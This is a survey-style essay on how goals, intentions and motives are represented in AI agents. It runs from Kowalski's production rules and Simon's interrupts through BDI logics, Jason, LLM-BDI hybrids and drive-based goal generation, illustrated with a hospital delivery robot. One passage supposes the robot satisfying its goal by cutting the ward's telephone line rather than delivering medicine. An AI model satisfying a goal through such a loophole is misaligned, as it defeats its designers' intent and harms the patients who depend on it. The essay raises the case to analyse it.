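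Robert Kowalski, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gives a longer example in *The Louse and the Mars Explorer*, a draft chapter of a book on logic and human thinking. A robot on Mars has four production rules:

- If the place ahead is clear and the robot hasn't been there, it goes there.
- If the place ahead is clear and the robot has been there, it turns right.
- If there is an obstacle ahead without signs of life, it turns right.
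- If there is an obstacle ahead with signs of life, it reports this to mission control and turns right.

In Kowalski's example, the robot starts at (0, 0) facing east and moves two squares to (2, 0). There it meets an obstacle, turns south and meets another. It turns west, towards a square it has already visited, and then north, where it finds life at (2, 1) and reports it. This report is the point of the mission for the designers, but Kowalski writes that for the robot, reporting is "just another action, like moving forward or turning right".

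Kowalski leaves the reader to work out what happens next. After reporting, the robot turns east and faces the first obstacle again. It goes on turning, reports the same life when it next faces north, and never leaves the square. The designers could fix this with another rule, but the example shows a practical difference between a designer's purpose and a goal in a program. A planner with the goal "mission control knows about the life at (2, 1)" would stop after the first report because its goal test would succeed, whereas the Mars robot has no such test.

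Rules like these are still useful. *Integrating Logic Programming and Production Systems* gives the example of a rule to get out of the way of an approaching car. The rule's implicit goal is to stay safe, but a pedestrian who had to derive the action from that goal might not move in time.

A programmer can also add goals to a production system. *The Fox and the Crow* describes one version in which the program keeps a stack of goals. If the top goal is to have an object and the program isn't near it, a rule puts "be near the object" on top of the stack. When the program gets there, another rule removes that goal, and a third then picks the object up. Kowalski objects that such rules lose their connection with the belief that justifies them. Here, that belief is that an animal has an object if it is near the object and picks it up, and the rule for approaching the object doesn't record it.

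### Kowalski's maintenance goals and the fox

Kowalski proposed a different way to make the purpose of a production rule explicit. In *A Logical Framework for Combining Goal-reduction, Condition-action Rules and More*, the next chapter of the draft, he argued that we can read condition-action rules as maintenance goals. His example is Aesop's fable of the fox who flatters a crow into singing, so that it drops its cheese. The fox has this standing goal:

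*Goal: If I become hungry, then I have food and I eat the food.*

Written this way, the goal is a logical statement, which can be true or false and can be used in deductions. The label "Goal" is essential. If the fox stored the same sentence as a belief, then when she became hungry she would infer that she had food and was eating it, and she might starve even though her knowledge base was consistent. When the sentence is stored as a goal, she has to make it true. Each time its condition comes true, she derives a new goal of making its conclusion true.

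The fox also believes that an animal has an object if it is near the object and picks it up. She believes that she is near the cheese if the crow has the cheese and sings, and that the crow sings if she praises it. She also believes that cheese is food and that food is a kind of object. Kowalski lets the fox do only one step of reasoning per cycle, and assumes that her first attempt to pick up the cheese fails.

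| Cycle | What the fox observes | Result of her reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is hungry | New goals: have food, eat it | None |
| 2 | Nothing new | Goals: be near food, pick it up, eat it | None |
| 3 | The crow has cheese | New belief: she will be near the cheese if the crow sings | None |
| 4 | Nothing new | Goals: the crow sings, pick up the cheese, eat it | None |
| 5 | Nothing new | Goals: praise the crow, pick up the cheese, eat it | Praises the crow |
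| 6 | She has praised the crow | Goals: pick up the cheese, eat it | Tries to pick it up |
| 7 | She has failed to pick it up | No change | Tries again |
| 8 | She has picked it up | Goal: eat the cheese | Eats it |
| 9 | She has eaten it | No achievement goals left | None |

The step from hunger to "have food" is forward reasoning, from a condition to a conclusion. In cycles 2, 4 and 5 the fox reasons backward by finding a belief whose conclusion matches her goal and adopting that belief's conditions as subgoals. STRIPS uses an operator's add list and preconditions in a similar way. The main addition is the forward step, which gives her an achievement goal that nobody had to type in. The maintenance goal remains after the ninth cycle and will apply again the next time she is hungry.

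Getting the cheese wasn't part of the fox's original goal and becomes one of her goals only when she notices the crow. If she had come across a dead rabbit first, the same maintenance goal could have led her to eat that. The production rule "if you see a crow with cheese, praise it" would produce the same flattery but would be no help with the rabbit.

Kowalski points out in a footnote that the fox could also satisfy her goal by preventing herself from becoming hungry, because in logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. This seems harmless for the fox, but suppose the hospital robot has the goal "if the ward asks for medicine, the medicine is on the ward". The robot could make that sentence true equally well by delivering the medicine or by cutting the ward's telephone line.

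In Kowalski's story the fox never considers prevention, because her procedure waits for the condition to come true and then works on the conclusion. That safeguard is in the procedure, not the goal. If a designer kept the goal but replaced the procedure with a planner that searches for any way to keep the sentence true, the planner might well find the telephone line. So two systems with the same goal and beliefs can behave quite differently, and to know what a system will do we need to know what counts as pursuing a goal in its procedure.

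In another footnote, Kowalski admits a gap in the cycle. The fox checks whether each action succeeds, but not whether her actions achieve their goal. If one of her beliefs is wrong, she could carry out every step and still have no food. The hospital robot could fail in the same way if it put the box down on the ward without noticing that somebody had already emptied it. Kowalski suggests adding a component to the cycle that tests beliefs and learns from the results.

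### Neisser's objection and Simon's reply

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that human thinking differs from that of any existing or planned program in three ways. Human thinking is part of a process of growth and development, it begins in close association with emotions, and it almost always serves many motives at once. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, conceded that Neisser had described the programs of the time correctly. Most of them seemed to have a single top-level goal, and everything they did served it. Simon set out to show that a program could serve many motives even if it did only a few things at a time.

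Such a program has to be able to stop working on a goal, and Simon listed four ways this can happen. The program may achieve the goal completely, for example by finding a proof. It may achieve the goal well enough, which Simon called satisficing, as when a chess program looks for a move that wins at least a pawn. It may run out of time and perhaps take the best option so far (impatience). Or it may give up after a certain set of methods has failed (discouragement). Without a rule for discouragement, our hospital robot might keep trying the handle of a locked pharmacy door until its battery ran out.

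Goals can then form a queue, so that a goal that arises while the program is busy waits until the current one ends. Simon noted that this works only if the goals take up a small fraction of the available time on average, and if each need produces its goal early enough. Suppose the robot's charging goal joins the queue at 20 percent battery, each delivery uses up to 12 percent, and the drive to the dock uses up to 3 percent. The robot can safely finish one delivery before it charges. But if two deliveries are ahead of charging in the queue, it may need 27 percent and run out before it reaches the dock.

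A program can also serve several motives through a single goal. Simon's example is a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats legally purchased roast beef, cooked, with a knife and fork. Simon argued that the program which decides when the goal has been met has a list of criteria, and that we could equally well say the man's goal is to dine in his dinner jacket. Normally we would say that his goal is to satisfy his hunger and that the rest is etiquette. Simon accepted that hunger may be more fundamental in some other sense. Chess programs already used several criteria at once to choose moves: protecting pieces, developing them, controlling the centre and restricting the opponent.

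Queues and criteria are too slow for emergencies, so Simon added an interrupt system that keeps monitoring while the main program runs and can suspend it when something urgent comes up. The trigger might be a sudden noise, a bodily need that passes a threshold, or an alarming memory. He connected these interruptions with emotion. An interruption needn't make behaviour less organised. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft drops what he is doing and starts an elaborate series of actions. But behaviour does become less organised if the stimulus is intense and persistent enough to keep interrupting the response as well, as it would in a robot that restarted its fire routine every time the alarm rang and so never finished it.

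Practice reduces the need for interruptions. An unskilled cyclist trying to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road, while a skilled one can do both. Simon described this change as replacing one program with another whose goal is to "carry on the conversation while keeping your balance". Keeping balance, which used to interrupt the conversation, is now one of the criteria in the goal.

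This is a good answer to the charge that a program can serve only one motive. Simon argued that programs looked single-minded largely because their criteria were too simple, not because they lacked any fundamental mechanism. His answer on emotion is more limited. It covers how emotion redirects behaviour, but he mostly left aside the feelings people report, beyond assuming that they come from bodily arousal. He postponed growth and development to another paper.

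His mechanisms also work better for some conflicts than for others. A queue helps if the robot can make both deliveries in turn, but not if two wards need the last package of insulin, because the second ward's goal will still be impossible after the wait. Multiple criteria don't help either, since no action meets both. The robot then faces the same kind of choice as Stockton's princess, and a designer has to supply a preference.

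### Who fills the slot

Simon used "motivation" to mean whatever controls attention at a given time. By that definition, a program with a goal and a search procedure has a motive, because its current goal controls what it attends to. But the definition doesn't explain why the program is working on that goal rather than another.

In STRIPS, a person types in the goal. Kowalski asks where the fox in his example got her goal of having the crow's cheese. He considers whether she wants food when she is hungry or wants anything she sees somebody else have. Either goal would lead a hungry fox to flatter the crow, but if she had just eaten, only the second would make her stop for the cheese. An observer can therefore sometimes discover the higher goal by changing the circumstances, while a designer can look it up in the program.

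Kowalski (2011), in *Conclusions of the book*, describes maintenance goals as the driving force of an agent's life, and Kowalski (2015), in *Computational Logic, Human Thinking and Action*, calls goals more fundamental than beliefs. Yet the fox's cycle has no step that adds, removes or revises a maintenance goal, so her beliefs change as she looks around but her higher goal stays as Kowalski wrote it. In his chapter on the Mars robot, Kowalski says it doesn't matter whether a wood louse's rules came from evolution or from a "Grand Designer". This seems right if we only want to predict what the louse will do. It is less satisfying if we want to know why a machine would pursue what its designers want, because the answer is then that they wrote the right goals, and the theory doesn't explain how they did so.

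A defender of the view could reply that people don't choose their first goals either. Nobody chooses to be hungry, but we still think hungry people have motives. On this account, motivation depends on what happens after the first goal is in place, not on where that goal came from. Simon's drives would let the robot's own condition trigger a goal whenever a need reached a threshold, but somebody would still have to choose the needs and set the thresholds.

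The view has a further problem even if we don't mind who sets the goal, because the goal may change while the robot is working. Suppose the robot is halfway to the ward with the medicine when a nurse's request replaces its goal with "blanket at ward 2". The planner starts again from the present state. The robot needs an empty gripper to pick up a blanket, and the quickest way to empty it is *put_down(medicine, corridor)*. The new plan is correct, but it leaves the medicine on the corridor floor.

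## The view that desires and intentions need their own logic

The medicine ended up on the corridor floor because nothing in the planner recorded that the robot had committed to delivering it. Ranking the goals would not fix this, because the robot would still put the medicine down if the blanket ranked slightly higher, and it might finish neither errand if the ranking changed every few minutes. In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman argued that people avoid this problem because they have intentions as well as beliefs and desires, and that an intention is not a combination of the other two. Several researchers then tried to write a logic with separate rules for intentions.

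### What intentions do

A desire to see a film tonight is one influence among many, and a desire to sleep may outweigh it. If I intend to see the film, I have settled the matter and will normally go without reconsidering. Suppose a robot can reach the ward equally well through the corridor or the courtyard. Its beliefs and desires give it no reason to prefer either route, but it has to take one, and once it has formed an intention it can stop comparing them.

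Because intentions have to be consistent, each one also limits which others the agent can adopt later. Intentions also prompt planning. The robot needs to work out how to get through the pharmacy door once it intends to deliver the medicine, but not while it merely desires to.

An intention is useful because it normally survives changes in which desire is strongest. This is a reason not to treat it as just the strongest desire of the moment plus a belief that one will act on it. Deliberation takes time, and an agent that reopened every question at every step would get little done. This argument is weaker for a robot that could recompute its best action instantly, but even that robot would have some use for intentions, because a nurse waiting on the ward needs to know what it is going to do.

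Designers who wanted to express this in logic needed a list of requirements. *Cohen and Levesque*, a page from an online survey of agent theories, lists seven derived from Bratman. For example, agents believe that what they intend is possible, tend to try again after a failure, and need not intend every side effect they expect.

### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, define commitment by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. In the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, agent $x$ has a persistent goal that $p$ when three clauses hold:

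$$\text{CHOOSE}(x, \text{LATER}\ p)$$

$$\text{BEL}(x, \neg p)$$

$$\text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x, p) \vee \text{BEL}(x, \Box\neg p),\ \neg\text{CHOOSE}(x, \text{LATER}\ p)\big)$$

Let $x$ be the robot and $p$ "the medicine is on the ward". The top line means that in every future the robot has chosen to aim for, the medicine is not on the ward now but will be later. The middle line means that the robot believes the medicine isn't there yet. The bottom line is the commitment. Before the robot stops aiming for the delivery, it must come to believe either that the medicine has arrived or that it never will ($\Box$ means "always").

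A robot with this goal can't give up just because the queue is long, a better errand has come along, or the ward no longer wants the medicine. Cohen and Levesque also define a weaker, relativised commitment, which the agent may drop when some further condition changes. The hospital would presumably want the robot's commitment to be relative to the ward's request.

They then define an intention to perform an action as a persistent goal to have done it, having believed immediately beforehand that one was about to. Requiring this belief excludes accidents. If the robot bumps a shelf and a package falls into its tray, it has acquired the package without intending to pick it up.

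In 1992 the computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out that the definitions have some strange consequences. Cohen and Levesque assume that agents don't hold on to goals forever. Suppose the robot has a persistent goal that the lift is repaired, is always right about whether the lift works, and never concludes that repair is impossible. It must eventually drop the goal, which it can do only once it believes that the lift works. Since that belief will be correct, somebody must have repaired the lift. The theory therefore implies that the lift will be repaired even if the robot never calls an engineer.

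Creel and colleagues block this by assuming that agents don't procrastinate forever. An agent must at some point form a plan that it expects to work and is about to carry out, unless it first comes to believe its goal is impossible. They also deal with Singh's objection that an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal has to be something the agent believes is not yet true, so an agent that has just rung an alarm can't have ringing it as a persistent goal. They solve this by tying each action to an expected outcome. The second ring is meant to warn whoever is within earshot now, so its purpose differs from the first ring's.

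### Rao and Georgeff's possible worlds

Cohen and Levesque build intention out of belief and choice. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat it as basic, on a par with beliefs and goals. (These are two of the five BDI frameworks that *Intentionality*, a set of course slides, lists. Another is KARO, which also represents what an agent is able to do.)

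Their logic uses possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. In this version each world is a tree. Its branches are the courses of action open to the agent, while the differences between worlds represent what the agent doesn't know. Suppose the robot is at the dock and can't tell whether a trolley is blocking the corridor:

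| | World where the corridor is clear | World where the corridor is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Branches the robot believes it has | corridor, courtyard, stay at dock | courtyard, stay at dock |
| Branches left in its goal worlds | corridor, courtyard | courtyard |
| Branches left in its intention worlds | courtyard | courtyard |

The robot's goal of delivering the medicine removes the branches where it stays at the dock. Its commitment to a route then removes the branches where it takes the corridor. It intends whatever is true in all its intention worlds, so it intends to go through the courtyard.

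Desires can conflict in this framework, but goals must be consistent, and the agent must believe it can achieve them. That belief requires a branch leading to the goal in every world the agent considers possible. If the robot also considered it possible that both routes were permanently blocked, it couldn't have the delivery as a goal. This requirement seems too strong as an account of human goals, since people set out for shops that may turn out to be shut.

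Under one of the axioms, an agent that intends a single basic action will attempt it. The hospital program lacked this step from intention to attempt. But the axiom only describes agents that take the step, so a programmer who wants the robot to satisfy it still has to write something like McCarthy's subroutine.

### Three kinds of commitment at the closed pharmacy

Rao and Georgeff express commitment as a rule about how long an intention lasts. For an agent with what they call single-minded commitment, the rule is:

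$$\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond p) \rightarrow \text{inevitable}\,\big(\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond p)\ \text{U}\ (\text{BEL}(p) \vee \neg\text{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond p))\big)$$

Here $\Diamond$ means "eventually", U means "until", "inevitable" means on every branch, and "optional" means on at least one. So an agent that intends to bring about $p$ keeps that intention until it believes $p$ is true or no longer believes $p$ is an option. A blindly committed agent drops the intention only when it believes $p$ is true. An open-minded agent can also drop the intention when $p$ is no longer among its goals.

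Let $p$ be "the medicine reaches the ward tonight", and suppose that the robot finds the pharmacy closed.

| Commitment | Closed for an hour | Closed for an hour, and the ward cancels its request | Closed until morning, with no other supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Keeps the intention | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Single-minded | Keeps the intention | Keeps it | Drops it |
| Open-minded | Keeps the intention | Drops it | Drops it |

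The middle column depends on the open-minded robot treating the cancellation as a reason to give up the goal. The single-minded robot will still be waiting outside when the pharmacist gets back, and will then deliver medicine that nobody on the ward wants.

The logic requires agents to believe that whatever they intend is achievable, so the blind robot can't accept that the medicine is unobtainable while it still intends to deliver it. Another axiom requires every agent to give up each intention eventually, and the blind robot can do that only by believing it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff prove as a theorem that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe it has achieved what it intended. The axioms therefore don't describe a real robot that waits outside the door forever.

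If the agent's beliefs are also true, it achieves what it intended. Rao and Georgeff admit that this result is less useful than one would like, since it holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally, much the same problem as with the lift. They then prove a version for single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and don't forget what they believed about the results.

Designers can mix the strategies. An agent might be open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. The robot would then abandon the delivery if the ward cancelled, but it wouldn't keep rethinking its route. This seems better for most hospital errands than any pure strategy.

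None of these rules covers a robot that gives up too early. It might read a "closed" sign that someone forgot to take down, drop the delivery, and then see a customer walk out with a package. Shapiro and Brewka (2007), in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, let an agent readopt a goal if it learns that it was wrong to think the goal impossible. This requires the robot to keep some record of requests it has dropped.

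### The dentist and the side-effect problem

If you intend to have a tooth filled and are certain that it will hurt, you don't thereby intend the pain. If it didn't hurt, you wouldn't complain that part of your plan had failed, and you wouldn't look for another source of pain. Similarly, a robot that expects its motor to wake a patient while it delivers medicine shouldn't drive past again if the patient sleeps through the noise, but it should try again if it fails to deliver the medicine.

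A logic of possible worlds can easily count an expected side effect as a goal. Cohen and Levesque require every world the agent chooses to be one it believes possible. If you choose only worlds where you get a filling, and you believe a filling always comes with pain, then every world you choose contains pain, and pain counts as one of your goals. So does anything else you believe is inevitable, such as tomorrow's sunrise.

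Cohen and Levesque's solution relies on persistence. If you later came to believe that the filling wouldn't hurt, you could stop choosing pain without believing that you had suffered any or that you never would. So pain was never a persistent goal, and you never intended it. Rao and Georgeff object that this doesn't help someone who will always believe that fillings hurt.

They block the inference at an earlier point. In their logic, every world the agent believes possible must have a matching goal world, but the agent can also have goal worlds that match nothing it believes possible:

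| World | Tooth filled | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| The world the patient believes possible | Yes | Yes |
| The goal world that matches it | Yes | Yes |
| An additional goal world | Yes | No |

The filling is a goal because it occurs in both goal worlds, but pain is not a goal because it is missing from one of them. The same construction works for intentions. The patient still believes that the filling will hurt and can use that belief when planning, for instance by bringing a painkiller to the appointment.

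This solution has a drawback. Bratman also held that it is irrational to intend something while believing you won't do it, but not irrational to intend it while unsure whether you will. He called this the asymmetry thesis. In another 1991 paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff concede that their logic models only a weak form of this thesis, while Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of it faithfully but leaves some side-effect problems unsolved.

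Neither logic can block purely logical consequences. In Rao and Georgeff's system, a robot that intends to deliver exactly two boxes also intends to deliver an even number of boxes, and it intends every logical truth.

Hobbs and Gordon avoid the problem without possible worlds. In *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, they use a rule that passes goals from effects to causes. If an agent wants something and believes that some event would cause it, by default the agent wants that event too. For example, if you want the light on, you want to flip the switch. The rule doesn't pass goals from causes to effects, so wanting a filling doesn't make you want what the filling causes.

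All of these proposals determine only which outcomes an agent intends. A robot that correctly classifies the noise as an unintended side effect may still wake the whole ward every night, because nothing in the logic makes the noise a reason against the plan.

### From the logic to AgentSpeak and Jason

The logics describe agents from outside and don't explain how to run one. The Procedural Reasoning System, one of the earliest BDI programs, had been developed separately, with fault detection on the Space Shuttle as its first application. In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language based on such systems. Jason is a later platform that runs an extended version of it. A plan for our robot might look like this:

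```
+!delivered(M, W) : in_stock(M) & open(pharmacy)
    <- !at(pharmacy); pick_up(M); !at(W); put_down(M).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, in this case a new goal of having medicine M delivered to ward W. The context comes next, and the body follows the arrow. An exclamation mark in the body indicates a subgoal. The interpreter repeats a cycle:

1. It updates the beliefs from the sensors and receives messages. A nurse's request adds the goal, which creates an event.
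2. It selects an event and finds the plans whose triggers match.
3. It discards any plan whose context doesn't follow from the current beliefs.
4. It chooses one of the remaining plans and makes it an intention, or adds it to the intention that the event came from.
5. It selects one intention and executes its next step.

When the interpreter reaches *!at(pharmacy)*, it creates a new event, finds a plan for driving there and puts that plan on top of the delivery plan. An intention is therefore a stack of partly completed plans.

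The language leaves out much of the logic, including possible worlds and trees of futures. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the practical systems Rao and his colleagues described store only beliefs about the present, as simple facts without "or" or "if". Jason allows rules for deriving beliefs, but our robot still couldn't store "the corridor is clear or blocked" and reason about both cases as it did in the table. The language also has no separate store of desires for the agent to choose from.

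The interpreter doesn't check that intentions are consistent with each other either. Suppose the robot is delivering medicine and fetching a blanket, and the interpreter takes a step from each intention in turn. The robot may drive to the pharmacy for the medicine, then to the laundry for the blanket, and then try to pick up the medicine in the laundry. A programmer can prevent this by marking a plan so that other intentions can't interrupt it, but has to notice the danger first.

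The programmer also determines how committed the robot is. If the pharmacy is closed when the request arrives, the context fails, no plan applies, and Jason creates a failure event. The programmer can write a plan for that event which keeps trying, looks for another supplier or tells the nurse. Without such a plan, the robot gives up on the delivery even if it believes the pharmacy will reopen in ten minutes, which is less commitment than any of Rao and Georgeff's three strategies requires.

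### Desires and intentions from one ranking

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2016), in *The rationale behind the concept of goal*, doubt that desires, goals and intentions need to be separate from the start. They represent an agent's preferences as ranked lists of acceptable outcomes, and use the agent's beliefs and norms to derive the different attitudes from those lists. Their logic is defeasible, meaning that one rule can override another's conclusion.

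An earlier version, *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (2015), contains an example about Alice, who on Saturdays would like to visit John, or failing that her parents, or failing that to watch a film. If John is sick, she would prefer not to visit him, but if she does, she would like the visit to be short. The Saturday rule takes priority over the sickness rule. This Saturday John is sick and away, and Alice believes she can't visit him while he is away, even briefly.

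Alice desires to visit John, and this is also her preferred outcome. But she believes he is away, so she instead intends the next option on her list, which is to visit her parents. She also intends not to visit John, because the sickness rule favours this and the Saturday rule's top choice no longer blocks it. So Alice intends something she doesn't desire. Rao and Georgeff's logic excludes this, because it lets an agent intend a course of action only if that is one of the agent's goals.

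For our robot, the list might be "insulin from the pharmacy, otherwise insulin from the next ward, otherwise tell the nurse there is none". When it finds the pharmacy closed, it still desires the pharmacy's insulin but intends to try the next ward. This is more helpful than a rule that only determines whether to drop the original intention. There is also a proof that the computation is feasible. However, someone has to list and rank the alternatives in advance, and a robot with only "insulin from the pharmacy" on its list would have nothing to fall back on.

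### BDI ontologies and language models

Recent work has focused more on connecting BDI to other software than on new axioms. Zuppiroli and colleagues built an ontology for mental states, which is a formal vocabulary for the kinds of things in that domain and the relations between them. They designed it around 18 questions that users should be able to answer with it, such as which beliefs led to a given desire, which desire an intention fulfils, and when an agent held a particular belief. If our robot used it, a nurse who found an unwanted box of insulin could trace the delivery back to a faulty stock reading at 14:05.

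The ontology was tested in two settings. In one, it was given to language models to see whether it would help them detect logical inconsistencies and describe mental states coherently. In the other, it was connected to SEMAS, a reasoning platform that converts facts in a standard web format into an agent's beliefs and converts the agent's mental states back into that format. The second setting is closer to the older BDI programs because the ontology is part of a running agent.

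Other projects put a language model inside the BDI cycle. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which beliefs and plans are sentences in ordinary language. Jason can use the plan above only if it can derive *open(pharmacy)* from its beliefs. NatBDI uses a model trained to detect when one sentence follows from another, so it might infer that the pharmacy is open from "the pharmacist is serving customers". But the model can infer something that doesn't follow, and the robot would then start a plan whose context doesn't hold. Agiollo and Omicini also cite work that uses language models to generate plans for a BDI agent's abstract goals while the agent is running.

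When a generative model drafts the plans, Nowaczyk uses BDI to decide where explicit checks belong. An adoption filter decides whether a suggested goal becomes an intention, perhaps after a feasibility check or human approval. A monitor then checks whether circumstances still support the intention, and a reconsideration policy determines when the agent should replan. This policy serves the same purpose as Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies, and the designer still has to choose how readily the agent reconsiders. The robot turns round in the corridor if it reconsiders too often, or waits all night outside the pharmacy if it reconsiders too little.

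These hybrids are one of several approaches. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes BDI agents, which come from the logical reasoning tradition, from assistants that engineers build to take over routine tasks. These assistants increasingly use language models, and their designers do not need to start from a theory of intention.

### Desires as inputs

The main objection to the BDI logics is that they leave out how an agent forms its goals and intentions. In *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, Wassel and Thomason complain that research on BDI agents has concentrated on how to achieve a given goal and paid little attention to how an agent gets from raw desires to reasonable goals. Rao and Georgeff noted a similar limit in their own paper, which deals only with how agents maintain intentions and leaves how they form intentions through deliberation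 to other work.

A defender can reply that the logic was meant to constrain motives, not to create them. Cohen and Levesque describe their principles as specifications for artificial agents and as an account of the rational balance among beliefs, goals, actions and intentions. The reply describes their aim fairly, and the closed pharmacy shows that the constraints matter. But the same constraints would apply equally to a robot with the persistent goal of getting the medicine to a thief's van in the loading bay. The logics help explain why a machine would pursue what its designers want only once it has the right desires.

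Wassel and Thomason think logic can do more than this. They represent a motive as a default, a rule by which a circumstance makes an outcome desirable unless a stronger motive overrides it. In their example, a traveller unpacks in a hotel and finds no toothpaste. He has a standing desire to brush his teeth at bedtime, and brushing requires toothpaste, so he derives a desire for toothpaste. He can't act on it yet because he doesn't know where to buy any. When he later passes a drugstore, he recognises the opportunity and goes in.

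The traveller derives the goal of buying toothpaste without being given it, and a robot could derive a desire for a spare battery in much the same way. But defaults don't resolve every conflict. If someone wants to get up out of ambition and wants just as strongly to stay in bed out of laziness, the logic allows two reasonable conclusions and provides no way to choose between them. The traveller's reasoning also has to start from his standing desire to brush his teeth, which Wassel and Thomason attribute to childhood training and habit.

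## The view that an autonomous system must generate its own goals

If the hospital robot derives its goals the way Wassel and Thomason's traveller derived his desire for toothpaste, the chain leads back to a nurse's request or a programmer's rule. Some researchers conclude that such a robot is an instrument, however well it plans, and that an autonomous system needs a source of goals that doesn't derive from other goals.

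"Autonomous" also has a weaker meaning, in which a system is more autonomous the less it depends on others. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe contrast this view with their own in *Autonomy*. Independence comes in degrees, but they treat the ability to generate goals as something a system either has or lacks. In their sense, a robot that decided by itself to restock a cupboard would be autonomous even if it needed a nurse to unlock the door, while one that made assigned deliveries for a year without help would not.

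### Cups, robots and greed

In *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) rank things by whether they have goals and motives. An object has only attributes and abilities. An agent is an object that serves a goal, whether its own or somebody else's. An autonomous agent also has motives, from which it generates goals.

Luck and d'Inverno's main example is a cup. An unused cup on a desk is an object. When you fill it with coffee, it becomes your agent for storing coffee, and it can go back to being an object afterwards. They don't think the cup contains a goal, only that it satisfies one. Whether the cup is an agent can still matter to other people. A waiter will leave a half-full cup on your table if he thinks it is yours, but may clear it away if he thinks nobody is using it.

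By this standard, a hospital robot with only assigned deliveries is in the same class as the cup. Luck and d'Inverno note that a robot acts on its surroundings while a cup is passive, but both get their purpose from outside. The ranking therefore leaves out much of what people usually mean by goal-directedness, such as the robot's ability to look for another route when a trolley blocks the corridor.

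In Luck and d'Inverno's framework, an agent would count as autonomous if it had a motive such as greed. Greed is not a goal, because it doesn't specify a state of affairs to bring about, but it may generate the goal of robbing a bank, which does. Luck and d'Inverno also describe a factory robot with motives of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. The robot normally generates goals of fitting tyres to cars, but it generates a goal of recharging when its power runs low and a goal of pausing when it is about to overheat.

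*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) argues that some agents must generate their own goals, because if every agent adopted its goals from another, the chain of adoption would never begin. This is a good reason to think that goals start somewhere, but they could start with the nurse, so the argument doesn't show that the robot must generate goals too.

The case for giving a machine its own motives is mostly practical. For example, a rover on Mars can contact ground control only occasionally, and should have something useful to do between contacts.

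### Encoding drives, generating goals and selecting among them

In a 2011 survey of motivation in intelligent systems, the roboticist Nick Hawes divided the design problem into three parts. A designer has to encode drives, which represent the system's needs. A mechanism must then generate particular goals from those drives and the current situation, and the system has to select which goals to act on.

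Luck and d'Inverno's 1998 paper encodes each motive as a triple $\langle m, v, b \rangle$, where $m$ is the kind of motive, $v$ is its strength, and $b$ records whether the strength is fixed. The hospital robot might have the motive $\langle \textit{hunger}, 0.7, \textit{false} \rangle$, whose strength rises as the battery drains. A motive could take control when its strength passes a threshold, or the strongest motive could always be in control.

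To generate goals, the agent consults a stored repository $B$ of goals it knows about. A function $E$ estimates how much a set of goals would do for the agent's motives, given the goals it already has. The agent adds the set with the largest effect:

$$g^* = \arg\max_{g \subseteq B} E(g), \qquad \textit{goals}_{\text{new}} = \textit{goals} \cup g^*$$

"Generating" a goal here means retrieving it from a repository. A greedy robot could form the goal of robbing a bank only if the repository already contained that goal or a set of conditions amounting to it.

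Goals can also come from unexpected events rather than drives. Paisner, Cox and colleagues built a system that notices when events don't go as expected, explains the cause, and generates a goal to deal with it. A hospital robot built this way might find its wheels slipping, infer that a pipe is leaking, and adopt the goal of having the pipe repaired. They found that their system outperformed a less flexible one under certain conditions. *A Framework for Goal Generation and Management* (2010) reports that a mobile robot, which explored unknown space and worked out what kinds of rooms it had found, also did better when it generated goals. Both results suggest that goal generation is useful, but they don't settle whether it makes a robot more than an instrument, since the mobile robot's builders presumably wanted the rooms explored.

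Selection becomes harder as goals multiply. Wyatt, Hanheide and colleagues expect robots to generate many goals just to fill gaps in their knowledge, and describe a system for choosing between them quickly. Simon's interrupts let an urgent need suspend other work, but they don't determine what should happen to the remaining goals. In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) point out that an agent that drops one motive may have to reassess others that depended on it or on the effects of pursuing it. They think this is more complicated with several independent motives than with one top-level goal. If our robot's only goal is to deliver medicine, it can drop every subgoal along with the delivery, but if it also needs to charge and map the building, it has to check whether the same trip down the corridor was going to serve those motives too.

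In Sloman's earlier work, as Luck and d'Inverno describe it, some motives specify goals directly, while a second layer contains "motive generators", which produce new motives, and "motive comparators", which resolve conflicts between them.

### The MADbot rover

MADbot is a robot control system that combines drives with a planner. *Motivations for MADbot* (Coddington, 2006) describes how it would run a simple Mars rover. Scientists give the rover two goals, to photograph objectives 2 and 3. The rover also has drives to take panoramic pictures, save energy, send its data to a lander and check its position. Each drive monitors a number and generates a goal when the number crosses a threshold.

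The panorama drive monitors the time since the last panorama and has a threshold of 100. The energy drive monitors the battery, which starts at 100 units, and has a threshold of 40. Adding up Coddington's figures for each action gives the following:

| Action | Time since last panorama | Battery | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from waypoint 1 to 2 | 16 | 92 | |
| Drive to waypoint 3 | 36 | 82 | |
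| Drive to waypoint 5 | 56 | 72 | |
| Drive to waypoint 4 | 76 | 62 | |
| Calibrate camera | 96 | 61 | |
| Photograph objective 2 | 116 | 56 | Take a panorama |
| Take panorama | 0 | 51 | |
| Calibrate camera | 20 | 50 | |
| Drive to waypoint 5 | 40 | 40 | |
| Drive to waypoint 3 | 60 | 30 | Recharge |

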